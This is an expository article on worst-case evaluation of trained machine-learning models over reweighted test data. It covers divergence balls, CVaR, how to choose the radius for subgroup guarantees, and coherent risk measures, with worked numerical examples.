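# Worst-case evaluation of machine-learning models over reweighted test data

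## Average test scores and reweighted test data

Worst-case evaluation over reweighted test data measures how badly a trained machine-learning model could perform if the people or cases it serves came to differ from those in its test data. The usual measure of performance is an average that weights every test record equally. The worst-case measure instead uses the weights that make average performance worst, within a stated limit. The idea comes from operations research and statistics. Hongseok Namkoong, John Duchi and others brought it into machine learning, first to train models and later to examine models that somebody else had already trained.

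A test set is a collection of records that played no part in training and for which the evaluator knows the right answer. In a medical application a record might hold a patient's age, history and blood results (the inputs) together with whether the patient turned out to have the disease (the label). The evaluator runs the model on the inputs, compares the prediction with the label and writes down a loss, a number that says how wrong the model is on that record. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a predicted quantity, such as a house price, the squared distance between prediction and truth is common. With losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ on $n$ records, the average loss is

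$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i ,$$

and under zero-one loss this is just the error rate.

If the records are independent draws from some population, the average loss estimates how well the model would do on that population, but it doesn't show where the errors fall. A small subgroup has little effect on the average, so a model can do badly on that subgroup and still have a low average loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, cite speech recognition systems that are inaccurate for people with minority accents, and facial recognition, video captioning and language identification systems whose performance varies with race, gender or age.

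A model that makes 50 errors on a test set of 1,000 records has an average error of 5 percent. Suppose 100 of the records belong to a group G, and 20 of the errors fall there. The model is then wrong on 20 percent of G and on about 3.3 percent of the other records (30 of 900), so the 5 percent average is not the error rate for either group.

### A change of mix is a set of weights

Whether this matters for the overall score depends on who turns up when the model is in use. In the test data G has a share of 10 percent. If a clinic in another town draws a share $s$ of its patients from G, and the model's error rate inside each group stays as it was, the overall error there is

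$$0.20\,s + 0.033\,(1-s).$$

Every ten percentage points that G gains add about 1.7 points to the overall error.

| Share of G | Weight on each record in G | Weight on each other record | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.11 | 3.3% |
| 10% (as tested) | 1 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.89 | 6.7% |
| 30% | 3 | 0.78 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 11.7% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 20.0% |

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) treats the same effect for any number of groups. For a fixed model, the change in average loss is the sum, over groups, of each group's loss times the change in its share. The change can be large only if the shares change a lot and the groups' losses differ widely. Average loss rises when the mix shifts towards groups with higher loss and falls when it shifts away from them. With two groups,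 the change is one group's gain in share times the difference between its loss and the other's. When G gains 20 percentage points of share and its error rate is 16.7 points above that of the rest, the overall error rate rises by 3.3 points, from 5% to 8.3%. A model with the same error rate in every group would have the same overall error rate under any mix of those groups.

The middle columns of the table show how to obtain these figures without collecting new records. We can imitate a population in which G makes up 30 percent by counting each of G's 100 records three times and each of the other 900 about 0.78 times. The 20 errors in G then contribute 60 and the 30 errors elsewhere contribute 23.3, for a total of 83.3 out of 1,000, or 8.3 percent again. A reweighting assigns each record a non-negative weight, with the weights averaging 1. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio, because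 each weight equals the frequency of that kind of record in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one.

Evaluators already use such weights when they know which population they have in mind. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) builds on the fact that suitably weighted data from one distribution can estimate performance on another. It applies this to comparisons between subgroups, weighting the data so that a chosen variable follows the same reference distribution in each subgroup and differences in that variable do not confound the comparison.

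As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, weighting records by the ratio of new to old group shares reproduces the new population only if inputs and outcomes are distributed within each group as they were before. Suppose the second clinic uses an older scanner on patients in G and the model's error rate among them rises to 35 percent. Weights that depend only on group membership will still give an error rate of 20 percent for G, whatever its share. Weights that also vary within G can reproduce the 35 percent, for example by multiplying the weight of its 20 misclassified records by 1.75 and that of its 80 correctly classified records by 0.81. The range of changes that a reweighting can represent therefore depends on how finely the weights are allowed to vary between records, which the evaluator has to decide.

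### The evaluation question

An evaluator who knew the second clinic's mix would compute one weighted average and stop. Usually nobody knows it. The model may go to many sites, or to one site whose patients change over the years, and at the time of testing there may be no data at all from the places where it will run. Duchi and Namkoong describe their worst-case objective as weighting of this kind without a known target, and the same description fits evaluation. The model stays fixed and the target population is unknown. The evaluator states which reweightings to take seriously and asks for the highest loss among them:

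$$\max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i .$$

Here $\mathcal{W}$ stands for the permitted reweightings. The collection of reweighted distributions that they produce is the ambiguity set.

The evaluator must limit which reweightings are allowed. Without a limit, one could put a weight of 20 on each of the 50 misclassified records and zero on the other 950, and the error rate would be 100 percent. The same is possible for any model that makes even one mistake, so an unlimited worst case cannot distinguish a good model from a poor one. If the ambiguity set contains only the original equal weights, the worst-case error rate is the original 5 percent. If the set also allows the share of G to rise to 30 percent, with nothing else changed, the worst-case error rate is 8.3 percent, but choosing this set requires the evaluator to suspect already that G is vulnerable. The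 method is most useful when nobody has identified the vulnerable group in advance, and the ambiguity set must then contain many different reweightings.

The worst-case value is an upper bound on the model's expected loss for any population in the ambiguity set, ignoring for now the error from computing it on a sample. A high value means that the model would do badly on at least one of these populations, but it doesn't indicate how likely that population is.

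Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, consider the alternative of testing on more data sets. Independent data sets from other sites are expensive, and the evaluator learns little from them if they resemble one another or differ in ways that nobody can characterize. Some data cannot be collected ethically. For example, a lender cannot ethically force its customers to change their spending habits to test a loan model. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, the standard tools for getting more out of one data set, both assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, which is the assumption in doubt.

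### From robust decisions to fixed models

The worst-case question is older than machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Later work in robust optimization, beginning with Soyster in 1973, dropped probabilities and planned for the worst outcome in a given set. The resulting decisions were very cautious because an unlikely outcome counted as much as a likely one. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses probabilities but assumes that the decision-maker does not know them exactly. The decision-maker instead considers a set of possible distributions, called an ambiguity set, and chooses the decision with the best expected result under the worst distribution in that set.

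For a long time researchers mostly described such sets by moments, such as means and variances. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include distributions that ample historical data would rule out. *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2013; discussion paper 2011) instead used all distributions close to the observed one, with closeness measured by a divergence, a number that grows as the weights move away from equality. The distributions within a given divergence form a divergence ball, and the largest divergence allowed is its radius. Ben-Tal and colleagues cite earlier uses of particular cases, a chi-squared version for inventory control and a Kullback–Leibler version for choosing investment portfolios. Control theorists and econometricians had also worked with Kullback–Leibler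 balls. The 2013 paper added a general treatment, with a proof that the resulting linear problems can still be solved efficiently for nearly all the usual divergences.

Duchi and Namkoong applied the construction to learning in a 2021 paper in the *Annals of Statistics*, treating the model's parameters as the decision. Their method finds each candidate model's worst average loss over a divergence ball around the training data and picks the model for which this loss is smallest. Ordinary training instead minimizes the equal-weight average loss. In their experiments, the robust models had somewhat worse average performance but lower losses on difficult subpopulations.

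Worst-case training looks for the model that minimizes the maximum loss over reweightings of the data. In evaluation the model is fixed, so only the maximization remains. This is computationally easier but statistically more demanding in one respect. A training procedure can use an upper bound on the worst-case loss, provided that lowering the bound also produces better models, whereas an evaluator who reports a figure for a particular model needs that figure to be accurate. Subbaswamy and colleagues remarked in 2021 that earlier research had concentrated on training and had paid little attention to estimating worst-case loss accurately. Their method is intended for someone like a third-party reviewer, who has a fixed model and a fixed test set. It finds the subpopulation of a chosen size with the highest average loss, and they suggest that developers could work on the weaknesses it exposes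 or report them to users as a "warning label".

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, considered all subpopulations above a given size that are defined by a chosen set of variables, called core attributes. These attributes may be continuous, like age or income. The search covers combinations of them, so the evaluator need not list the intersections of disadvantaged groups beforehand. An expanded version with the same title, and with Mittal as an additional author, has since appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research*.

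### Two meanings of the radius

Divergence balls are used for two purposes in this literature, with formulas that look almost identical. The two uses differ in what happens to the radius as the amount of data grows.

Ben-Tal and colleagues wanted protection against sampling error. The population in their setting does not change; the trouble is that a finite sample gives only approximate probabilities. Their radius is accordingly inversely proportional to the number of observations, with a constant taken from the chi-squared distribution, so that the ball is an approximate confidence set for the true probabilities. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, worked out what this does to an average loss. With a radius of $\rho/n$, and a suitably scaled divergence, the worst-case average exceeds the ordinary average by approximately

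$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} ,$$

which is the familiar margin of error from elementary statistics. In the example the variance of the zero-one loss is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. For 95 percent confidence $\rho$ is 3.84, and the margin comes to about 1.35 percentage points: the true error rate on the population that supplied the test set plausibly lies between 3.65 and 6.35 percent. With 100,000 records and the same error rate, the margin would be 0.14 points. Kuhn and colleagues note that when the radius shrinks to zero while the observed distribution approaches the true one, the robust problem turns back into the ordinary one.

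A ball of that size allows for little change in the population. If divergence is measured as the average squared distance of the weights from 1, the radius for 1,000 records is 0.0038, which lets the share of G rise from 10 percent to about 11.9 percent. With 100,000 records, the share can reach only 10.2 percent. Tripling the share of G, as in the second clinic, gives a divergence of 0.44, more than a hundred times the radius for 1,000 records. Collecting more data from the first clinic makes the mismatch worse, because it shrinks the ball around the wrong population.

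To cover a changed population, the radius has to stay fixed as the number of records grows, as it does in Duchi and Namkoong's work. If the evaluator sets it at 0.44, just large enough to admit the tripling of G, the worst-case error over the whole ball is about 19.5 percent, and it would be the same for 100,000 records with the same error rate. This is much higher than 8.3 percent because the ball also contains reweightings that put extra weight directly on the misclassified records, both inside and outside G. More data make the figure more precise but don't move it towards the average. A robust score with a radius of $\rho/n$ is therefore no evidence that a model will withstand a new population, even though it is also defined as a worst case over distributions.

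### Records that are not in the data

Reweighting changes only how much each existing test record counts. If the test set contains no children, no choice of weights can show how the model performs on children, even with a larger radius. In a hospital example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, an evaluator can use emergency-department data to examine what would happen if some kinds of case became more frequent, but cannot reliably estimate how the model would perform in an intensive care unit, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department. This limit also applies when the target population is known. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* requires the reference data to cover every group in the new population before weighting can represent that population in full.

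The restriction to observed records is partly deliberate. When the ambiguity set contains only distributions on those records, as in the version that Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced, finding the worst one means choosing finitely many weights. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a finite convex program, a class of problems for which good algorithms exist. Wasserstein balls are ambiguity sets without the restriction. They limit how far probability can be moved from the observed records to other points, so their distributions can put weight on records that nobody has seen. Duchi and Namkoong regard that property as attractive but computationally demanding, because the worst case over a Wasserstein ball has a tractable form only under restrictive conditions.

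## Which reweightings are allowed and how the worst one is computed

An evaluator who has no specific group in mind needs a general rule for which weights to allow. Most work on reweighting either limits how far the weights depart from 1 on average or caps the largest single weight. The calculations below use whole-record reweighting, in which the weight on a record may depend on everything in it, including the label and therefore the loss. If the weights may depend only on a few chosen attributes, the same formulas apply to the average loss given those attributes.

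### Limits on the average departure from equal weights

An f-divergence applies a convex function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, to every weight and averages the results:

$$D_f(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(w_i).$$

Equal weights have divergence zero, and no reweighting has a negative divergence, because $f$ is convex and the weights average 1. The divergence ball of radius $\rho$ consists of all reweightings with $D_f(w)\le\rho$.

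Duchi and Namkoong work mostly with the Cressie–Read family, in which a single exponent $k$ selects the function:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)} .$$

Setting $k=2$ gives $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, the chi-square divergence. As $k$ approaches 1, the formula approaches $t\log t-t+1$, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The factor of one half in the chi-square divergence is a convention that some papers omit. The earlier radius of 0.44, which was just large enough to allow tripling group G's weight, was an average of squared distances without this factor. With the factor, it becomes 0.22. All radii from here on include the factor unless otherwise stated.

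Every $f_k$ has the same curvature at $t=1$, so the choice of $k$ hardly matters when all the weights are close to 1, but it matters a great deal for large weights.

| Exponent $k$ | $f_k(0)$ | $f_k(2)$ | $f_k(10)$ | Worst-case error at radius 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kullback–Leibler) | 1.00 | 0.39 | 14.0 | 24.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 22.8 | 21.9% |
| 2 (chi-square) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40.5 | 19.5% |
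| 4 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 830 | 13.9% |

The last column is for the test set of 1,000 records with 50 errors. A larger exponent makes a heavy weight add more to the divergence, so the same radius leaves less room for concentrating weight on the errors. Duchi and Namkoong describe this as the ball shrinking as $k$ grows, which is right for reweightings that put heavy weights on high-loss records, the kind that push up the worst case. It is not right for reweightings without heavy weights. A weight of zero adds $1/k$ to the divergence, which falls as $k$ rises, so dropping a few records and spreading their weight thinly over the rest has a smaller divergence at $k=4$ than at $k=2$.

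A radius is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the divergence and the convention. The exponent also determines how heavy the loss's tail can be while the worst case stays finite. The chi-square worst case is finite if the loss has finite variance, whereas the Kullback–Leibler worst case requires the exponential of some multiple of the loss to have a finite mean. Zero-one loss meets both conditions. When the loss is occasionally very large, small exponents also make the worst case harder to estimate from a sample.

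### Every subgroup above a minimum size

It is hard to explain to a hospital what a radius of 0.22 protects against. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* starts instead from the smallest share $\alpha$ of the population that a subgroup may have. A distribution $Q$ counts as a subgroup of size at least $\alpha$ if the population $P$ is a mixture of $Q$ and something else:

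$$P=aQ+(1-a)Q' \quad\text{for some } a\ge\alpha .$$

The remainder $Q'$ can be any distribution. The definition doesn't require a rule, such as "women over 60", for deciding who belongs to the subgroup, and a record may belong to it in part.

This set of subgroups is the same as the set of reweightings in which no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$. To see this, suppose first that $Q$ is such a subgroup. Then $aQ$ is one part of $P$, so it cannot exceed $P$ anywhere, and the weight that turns $P$ into $Q$ is at most $1/a$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. A group that makes up a tenth of the population can become at most ten times as frequent, at which point it is the whole population. In the other direction, take any weights $w$ with average 1 and none above $1/\alpha$, and assign the remainder the weights

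$$w'=\frac{1-\alpha w}{1-\alpha}.$$

The weights $w'$ are non-negative because $w$ is capped at $1/\alpha$, and they average 1. Since $\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'=1$ on every record, mixing the distributions weighted by $w$ and $w'$ in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ gives back the original population. Every capped reweighting is therefore a subgroup that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the same limit for $N$ records as a cap of $1/(\alpha N)$ on the probability of each record.

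Sorting the records by loss is enough to find the worst capped reweighting. The records with the highest losses get the maximum weight $1/\alpha$ until the total weight is used up, which happens after $\alpha n$ records. (If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the last record gets a partial weight.) No other allowed reweighting gives a higher average loss, because moving weight from a record with a higher loss to one with a lower loss lowers the average. The worst-case loss is therefore the average of the highest $\alpha$ share of the losses. This is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which investors use to describe how much a portfolio loses on its worst days.

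In the test set of 1,000 records, with $\alpha$ at 10 percent, the worst group contains all 50 misclassified records and any 50 of the correctly classified ones, so the CVaR is 50 percent. In general, the CVaR of zero-one loss is the error rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 100 percent. For this model it reaches 100 percent at $\alpha=5$ percent, where the worst group contains only the 50 misclassified records.

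Group G also has 100 members, but its error rate is only 20 percent. The worst group's rate is higher because its members were chosen after the errors were known. It replaces 30 of G's correct records with the 30 errors outside G. Those 50 errors may share some real characteristic, but the calculation would return 50 percent even if they were scattered at random. CVaR with whole-record weights is a valid upper bound on the error rate of every group with at least 10 percent of the records, but it does not estimate the error rate of any group that somebody could recognize in advance.

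### Why only losses above a cutoff count

The worst case also has a second formula, called its dual, that contains no weights at all. Write $(x)_+$ for $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\;\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+\right\}.$$

Because the weights average 1, the weighted average loss equals $\eta$ plus the weighted average of $\ell_i-\eta$, for any number $\eta$. Dropping the negative terms cannot lower this average, and neither can raising each remaining weight to its maximum, $1/\alpha$. The expression in braces is therefore an upper bound on the worst case for every $\eta$. The bound is exact when $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst $\alpha$ share from the rest, because the worst weights are $1/\alpha$ above that point and zero below it.

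Losses below the cutoff do not affect the result, so improving the model on records it already handles well leaves the CVaR unchanged. In the example the best cutoff is $\eta=0$, which gives $0+10\times0.05=0.5$. A cutoff of 0.5 gives a weaker bound of 0.75.

For a Cressie–Read ball with $k>1$, write $k_*=k/(k-1)$. Duchi and Namkoong give the dual as

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\bigl(1+k(k-1)\rho\bigr)^{1/k}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+^{k_*}\right)^{1/k_*}\right\}.$$

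As before, the argument starts by subtracting $\eta$ and dropping the negative terms. The weights no longer have individual caps, but the radius limits the average of $w_i^k$ to $1+k(k-1)\rho$. The formula then follows from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by such power averages of its two factors. For the chi-square ball, both exponents are 2, so Hölder's inequality becomes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the constant in front is $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$.

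CVaR gives every record above the cutoff the same weight, but in a chi-square ball the worst weights increase in proportion to how far the loss exceeds the cutoff. Suppose a small regression test set has ten records with squared errors 9, 6, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2.5. The table shows the worst weights for these records under a cap with $\alpha$ at 30 percent and in a chi-square ball of radius 1.17.

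| Loss | Weight under the cap | Weight in the chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.33 | 4.71 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 1.63 |
| 2 (two records) | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 or 0 (five records) | 0 | 0 |
| **Worst-case loss** | **6.33** | **6.77** |

The chi-square cutoff is 1.35, so the five records with losses of 1 or 0 drop out.

If the radius is small enough, the cutoff lies below the smallest loss and no record drops out. The chi-square worst case then has a closed form:

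$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} ,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss. Applied to the ten records above, this expression gives 6.83, slightly more than the true worst case, because reaching 6.83 would take negative weights on the records with zero loss.

Over a Kullback–Leibler ball, the worst weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$ for some positive $\lambda$, so every record keeps some weight, though the weight on low-loss records may be negligible.

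Finding the worst reweighting takes little computation, and the evaluator has to run the model on each record only once. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) points out that the capped weights form a polytope, a region with flat sides, so the search remains a linear program even with further linear constraints. Levy and colleagues put the running time for the CVaR and chi-square problems at order $n\log n$ once the losses are known, which is about the time it takes to sort them.

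### What radius covers every group of a given size

The two kinds of limit can be compared by asking how large a divergence ball must be to contain every group of size at least $\alpha$. Consider a group with a share of exactly $\alpha$. Its members have weight $1/\alpha$ and everyone else has weight zero, so the average squared weight is $\alpha\times1/\alpha^2=1/\alpha$. Since the weights average 1, the chi-square divergence is half of the average squared weight minus 1:

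$$\rho=\frac12\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right).$$

No smaller ball will do, because this group must be inside. This ball is also large enough for all the other groups. If no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, each squared weight is at most $1/\alpha$ times the weight itself, so the average squared weight is at most $1/\alpha$ as well. For groups of at least 10 percent the radius is $(10-1)/2=4.5$. (The radius of 1.17 for the ten regression records came from the same formula, with $\alpha$ at 30 percent.)

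The worst-case error rate over this ball, for the model with a 5 percent average error, is

$$0.05+\sqrt{9\times0.05\times0.95}\approx0.70 .$$

That is 20 points above the CVaR, even though both ambiguity sets cover every group of 10 percent or more. The chi-square ball also contains other reweightings that don't correspond to any such group. Its worst one gives each of the 50 errors a weight of about 14.1 and each correct record a weight of about 0.31. A weight of 14.1 exceeds CVaR's cap of 10, but the chi-square ball limits only the average squared weight, and the low weights on the correct records keep that average within the limit.

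The same reasoning works for any f-divergence. Between 0 and $1/\alpha$, a convex function lies on or below the line joining its values at those points, so the smallest sufficient radius is $\alpha f(1/\alpha)+(1-\alpha)f(0)$. For the Cressie–Read family, this radius is $(\alpha^{1-k}-1)/(k(k-1))$, or $\log(1/\alpha)$ in the Kullback–Leibler case.

| Ambiguity set covering every 10% group | Radius | Worst-case error |
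|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 2.30 | 88.5% |
| Cressie–Read ball, $k=1.5$ | 2.88 | 77.5% |
| Chi-square ball | 4.5 | 70.4% |
| Cressie–Read ball, $k=4$ | 83.25 | 59.5% |
| Weights capped at 10 (CVaR) | – | 50.0% |
| *For comparison: group G alone* | – | *20.0%* |

As $k$ increases, the figures fall towards the CVaR, which Duchi and Namkoong treat as the limiting member of the family. An evaluator who cares only about groups above a certain size has no reason to accept the larger figures, because the cap covers the same groups with the smallest possible set of reweightings.

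How loose these bounds are depends on which examples the model gets wrong. If the model were wrong on every member of G and right on everyone else, the average error would be 10 percent, and both the CVaR and the chi-square worst case would be 100 percent, equal to G's error rate. The bounds are loose in the running example because the model is wrong on only some members of G.

### The radius in *Fairness Without Demographics*

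The best-known use of a chi-square ball to protect groups of a minimum size is in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). They studied services, such as speech recognizers, that providers keep retraining on data from current users. If the model works badly for a minority, some of them leave, the next training set contains fewer of their records, and the next model may serve them worse still. Because the provider often doesn't know who belongs to which group, Hashimoto and colleagues trained the model to minimize its worst-case loss over a ball large enough to contain every group above a minimum share.

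They tested this on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers typed with the system and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. Compared with ordinary training, robust training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell only slightly for the other group.

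Their radius is much larger than the groups require. They define the chi-square divergence without the half and set the radius to $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. Under that convention the smallest sufficient radius is $1/\alpha-1$, so for groups of 10 percent they use 81 where 9 would do. The difference comes from a step in their proof. They bound the squared distance of the weight from 1 by its value inside the group, $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, and apply this bound to the whole population, although 90 percent of the population has a weight of zero and a squared distance of only 1. (For a group with more than half of the population the step fails and the radius is too small. This does no harm in their application, where the radius depends on the smallest of several groups.)

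A ball of radius 81 contains every reweighting that puts all the weight on a single group, provided the group makes up at least 1/82, or about 1.2 percent, of the records. In the running example, the 50 errors are 5 percent of the records, so the ball contains the reweighting that puts all the weight on them, and the worst-case error is 100 percent. It would also be 100 percent for any other model with an error rate above 1.2 percent. This is a correct but uninformative upper bound on the error rate of a 10 percent group.

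The paper also changes conventions. The constant in its dual formula is $\sqrt{1+2(1/\alpha-1)^2}$, which is correct for a divergence defined with a factor of 1/2. The paper's definition leaves out that factor, so the 2 in the constant should be absent. When $\alpha$ is 10 percent, the printed constant is 12.8, the constant that matches the definition is 9.1, and the constant for the smallest ball that contains all the groups is only 3.2. Each error makes the bound larger, so the guarantee for minority groups still holds.

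Later work has kept the larger-than-necessary radius. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) include the factor of $\tfrac12$ consistently and use a radius of $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 40.5 at $\alpha=0.1$, where 4.5 would suffice. They correctly prove that the worst group's loss is at most the CVaR, and that the CVaR is at most the chi-square worst case. This ordering also holds with the smaller radius. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the radius of Hashimoto and colleagues unchanged, with $\alpha=0.1$ as its example.

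This may not matter much in training. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the cutoff $\eta$ can be tuned directly, in which case the nominal radius hardly matters. But an evaluator who reports the worst-case loss itself should rederive the radius from the group size before copying a formula from a training paper.

### Coherent risk measures and mixtures of group sizes

CVaR and the divergence-ball worst cases are what financial mathematicians call coherent risk measures. A risk measure $R$ turns a distribution of losses into one number, and it is coherent if it satisfies four axioms.

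- *Monotonicity.* If one model's loss is at least as high as another's on every record, its risk is at least as high.
- *Translation equivariance.* Adding a constant $c$ to every loss adds $c$ to the risk.
- *Positive homogeneity.* Multiplying every loss by a positive constant multiplies the risk by the same constant.
- *Convexity.* The risk of a blend of two losses is at most the same blend of their risks. If a coin toss decides which of two models handles each record, the risk of the expected losses is no higher than the average of the two models' risks.

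A worst case over reweightings has all four properties. For fixed weights, the weighted average is linear in the losses, so it is homogeneous. It is monotone because the weights are non-negative, and adding a constant to every loss changes the average by that constant because the weights average 1. Taking the maximum over many sets of weights preserves these properties, and the result is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions.

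The axioms exclude some plausible scores, such as the average loss plus three standard deviations, if used for every model. This formula gives the worst case over a chi-square ball of radius 4.5 when weights are allowed to be negative. A model that is wrong on 90 percent of the records would score $0.9+3\times0.3=1.8$, while one that is wrong on all of them would score 1. Making the model worse would improve its score, which violates monotonicity. With non-negative weights, the true worst case over the ball is 1 for both models.

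The connection also runs in the other direction. Under mild technical conditions, standard duality results show that every coherent risk measure is the worst-case average over some set of reweightings. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* uses this to relate coherent measures back to subgroups. If the measure depends only on the distribution of the losses, and not on which records they belong to, it equals

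$$\sup_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\int_{(0,1]}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\,d\lambda(\alpha)$$

for some collection $\Lambda$ of probability distributions over group sizes. Each $\lambda$ is a recipe for mixing the worst groups of different sizes, and the measure takes the worst recipe that $\Lambda$ allows. The result is essentially the Kusuoka representation from the theory of risk measures, and the converse half assumes a population that one can divide as finely as one likes. It covers whole-record divergence balls. It doesn't cover an ambiguity set that only lets the share of G rise to 30 percent, because there the answer depends on whether the high losses fall inside G.

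The chi-square weights on the ten regression records are an example of such a mixture. They fall in steps from 4.71 to 2.86, 1.63, 0.40 and zero. Mixing the worst 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of the records in proportions of about 18, 25, 37 and 20 percent gives the same weights. The CVaRs at those sizes are 9, 7.5, 6.33 and 4.6, and their average, weighted by those proportions, is 6.77, the worst-case loss found before.

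For the test set of 1,000 records, the 70.4 percent error in the chi-square ball is a weighted average of the errors at two group sizes. The error on the full test set, 5 percent, gets about 31 percent of the weight, and the CVaR at $\alpha=5$ percent, which is 100 percent, gets about 69 percent. The radius was chosen to cover groups of 10 percent, but the result depends mostly on a group half that size. Duchi and Namkoong remark that it is challenging to connect a radius precisely with a subpopulation size, and this example shows why. The radius guarantees that the ball contains all groups above some size, but no single size reproduces the worst case for every model.

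An evaluator can also choose the mixture directly. In the running example, putting half the weight on the ordinary average and half on the CVaR at 10 percent gives 27.5 percent. The evaluator then has to defend the proportions, but everyone can see what they are.

### Moving records instead of reweighting them

A Wasserstein ball limits how much probability moves and how far, so one of its distributions might replace a patient aged 49 with an otherwise identical patient aged 51 who is not in the test set. Tripling the share of G is a moderate reweighting, but it may be a large Wasserstein change if the members of G have very different records from everyone else, because a fifth of the total probability has to move that far. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) contrasts its own approach, which covers every sufficiently large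 subpopulation, with a Wasserstein ball that forbids label changes and covers local perturbations of the inputs. A Wasserstein ball is therefore better suited to testing whether small changes to individual inputs would worsen the model's performance, and a reweighting set to testing the effect of a change in the mix of cases. Evaluation over a Wasserstein ball also requires the loss at points that are not in the test set, so the evaluator has to assume the correct labels there.

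## Which variables may shift

In the running example, the whole-record worst case at $\alpha=10$ percent is 50 percent, far above group G's 20 percent, because the weights can depend on which records the model gets wrong. An evaluator who cares about recognizable groups, such as older patients or patients from one region, can prevent this by letting the weights depend only on chosen variables.

### Three kinds of reweighting

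Each definition below keeps the cap of $1/\alpha$ on the weights, and $E$ stands for the average over the population.

**Whole-record reweighting**, which papers call joint, is the kind used so far, with weights that may depend on everything in the record. The worst case is the CVaR of the loss itself:

$$V_{\text{record}}(\alpha)=\max_{w}\;\{E[w\,\ell]\;:\;0\le w\le 1/\alpha,\;E[w]=1\}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell).$$

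**Attribute reweighting**, which papers call marginal, lets the weight depend only on the core attributes $Z$, the variables that define the subgroups of interest. Records with the same $Z$ then have the same weight, so only their average loss matters. This average is the conditional risk, $\mu(Z)=E[\ell\mid Z]$, and the worst case is its CVaR:

$$V_Z(\alpha)=\max_{w}\;\{E[w(Z)\,\mu(Z)]\;:\;0\le w\le 1/\alpha,\;E[w]=1\}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu(Z)).$$

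**Conditional reweighting** keeps the distribution of some variables $F$ as it is and changes how other variables $M$ are distributed among records with the same $F$. For example, it can change how often doctors order a blood test for patients of a given age without changing the ages. The weights must average 1 at every value of $F$, and not merely overall:

$$V_{M\mid F}(\alpha)=\max_{w}\;\{E[w(F,M)\,\ell]\;:\;0\le w\le 1/\alpha,\;E[w\mid F]=1\}.$$

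### Why the whole-record value is never smaller

A weight that depends only on $Z$ is a special case of a weight that depends on the whole record. Every attribute reweighting therefore also counts as a whole-record reweighting at the same $\alpha$, and the maximum over the larger collection cannot be smaller:

$$V_{\text{record}}(\alpha)\ge V_Z(\alpha).$$

The two values are equal exactly when one of the best whole-record weightings depends only on $Z$. This is always so if $Z$ determines the loss, because then $\mu(Z)=\ell$. Duchi and colleagues, who take $Z$ to be all the model's inputs, write that the whole-record value is greater unless the inputs determine the label. That condition is sufficient for equality but not necessary. Suppose all 50 errors fell in G, so that the model was wrong on half of the group. At $\alpha=10$ percent, the best whole-record weighting must put a weight of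 10 on each error and can put the same weight on any 50 correct records. If those are the 50 correct records in G, the weighting depends only on membership of G, and both values are 50 percent.

The dual formula for CVaR limits how far apart the two values can be. Putting the best cutoff for $\mu(Z)$ into the formula for $\ell$ gives

$$V_{\text{record}}(\alpha)-V_Z(\alpha)\le\frac{1}{2\alpha}\,E\,|\ell-\mu(Z)| .$$

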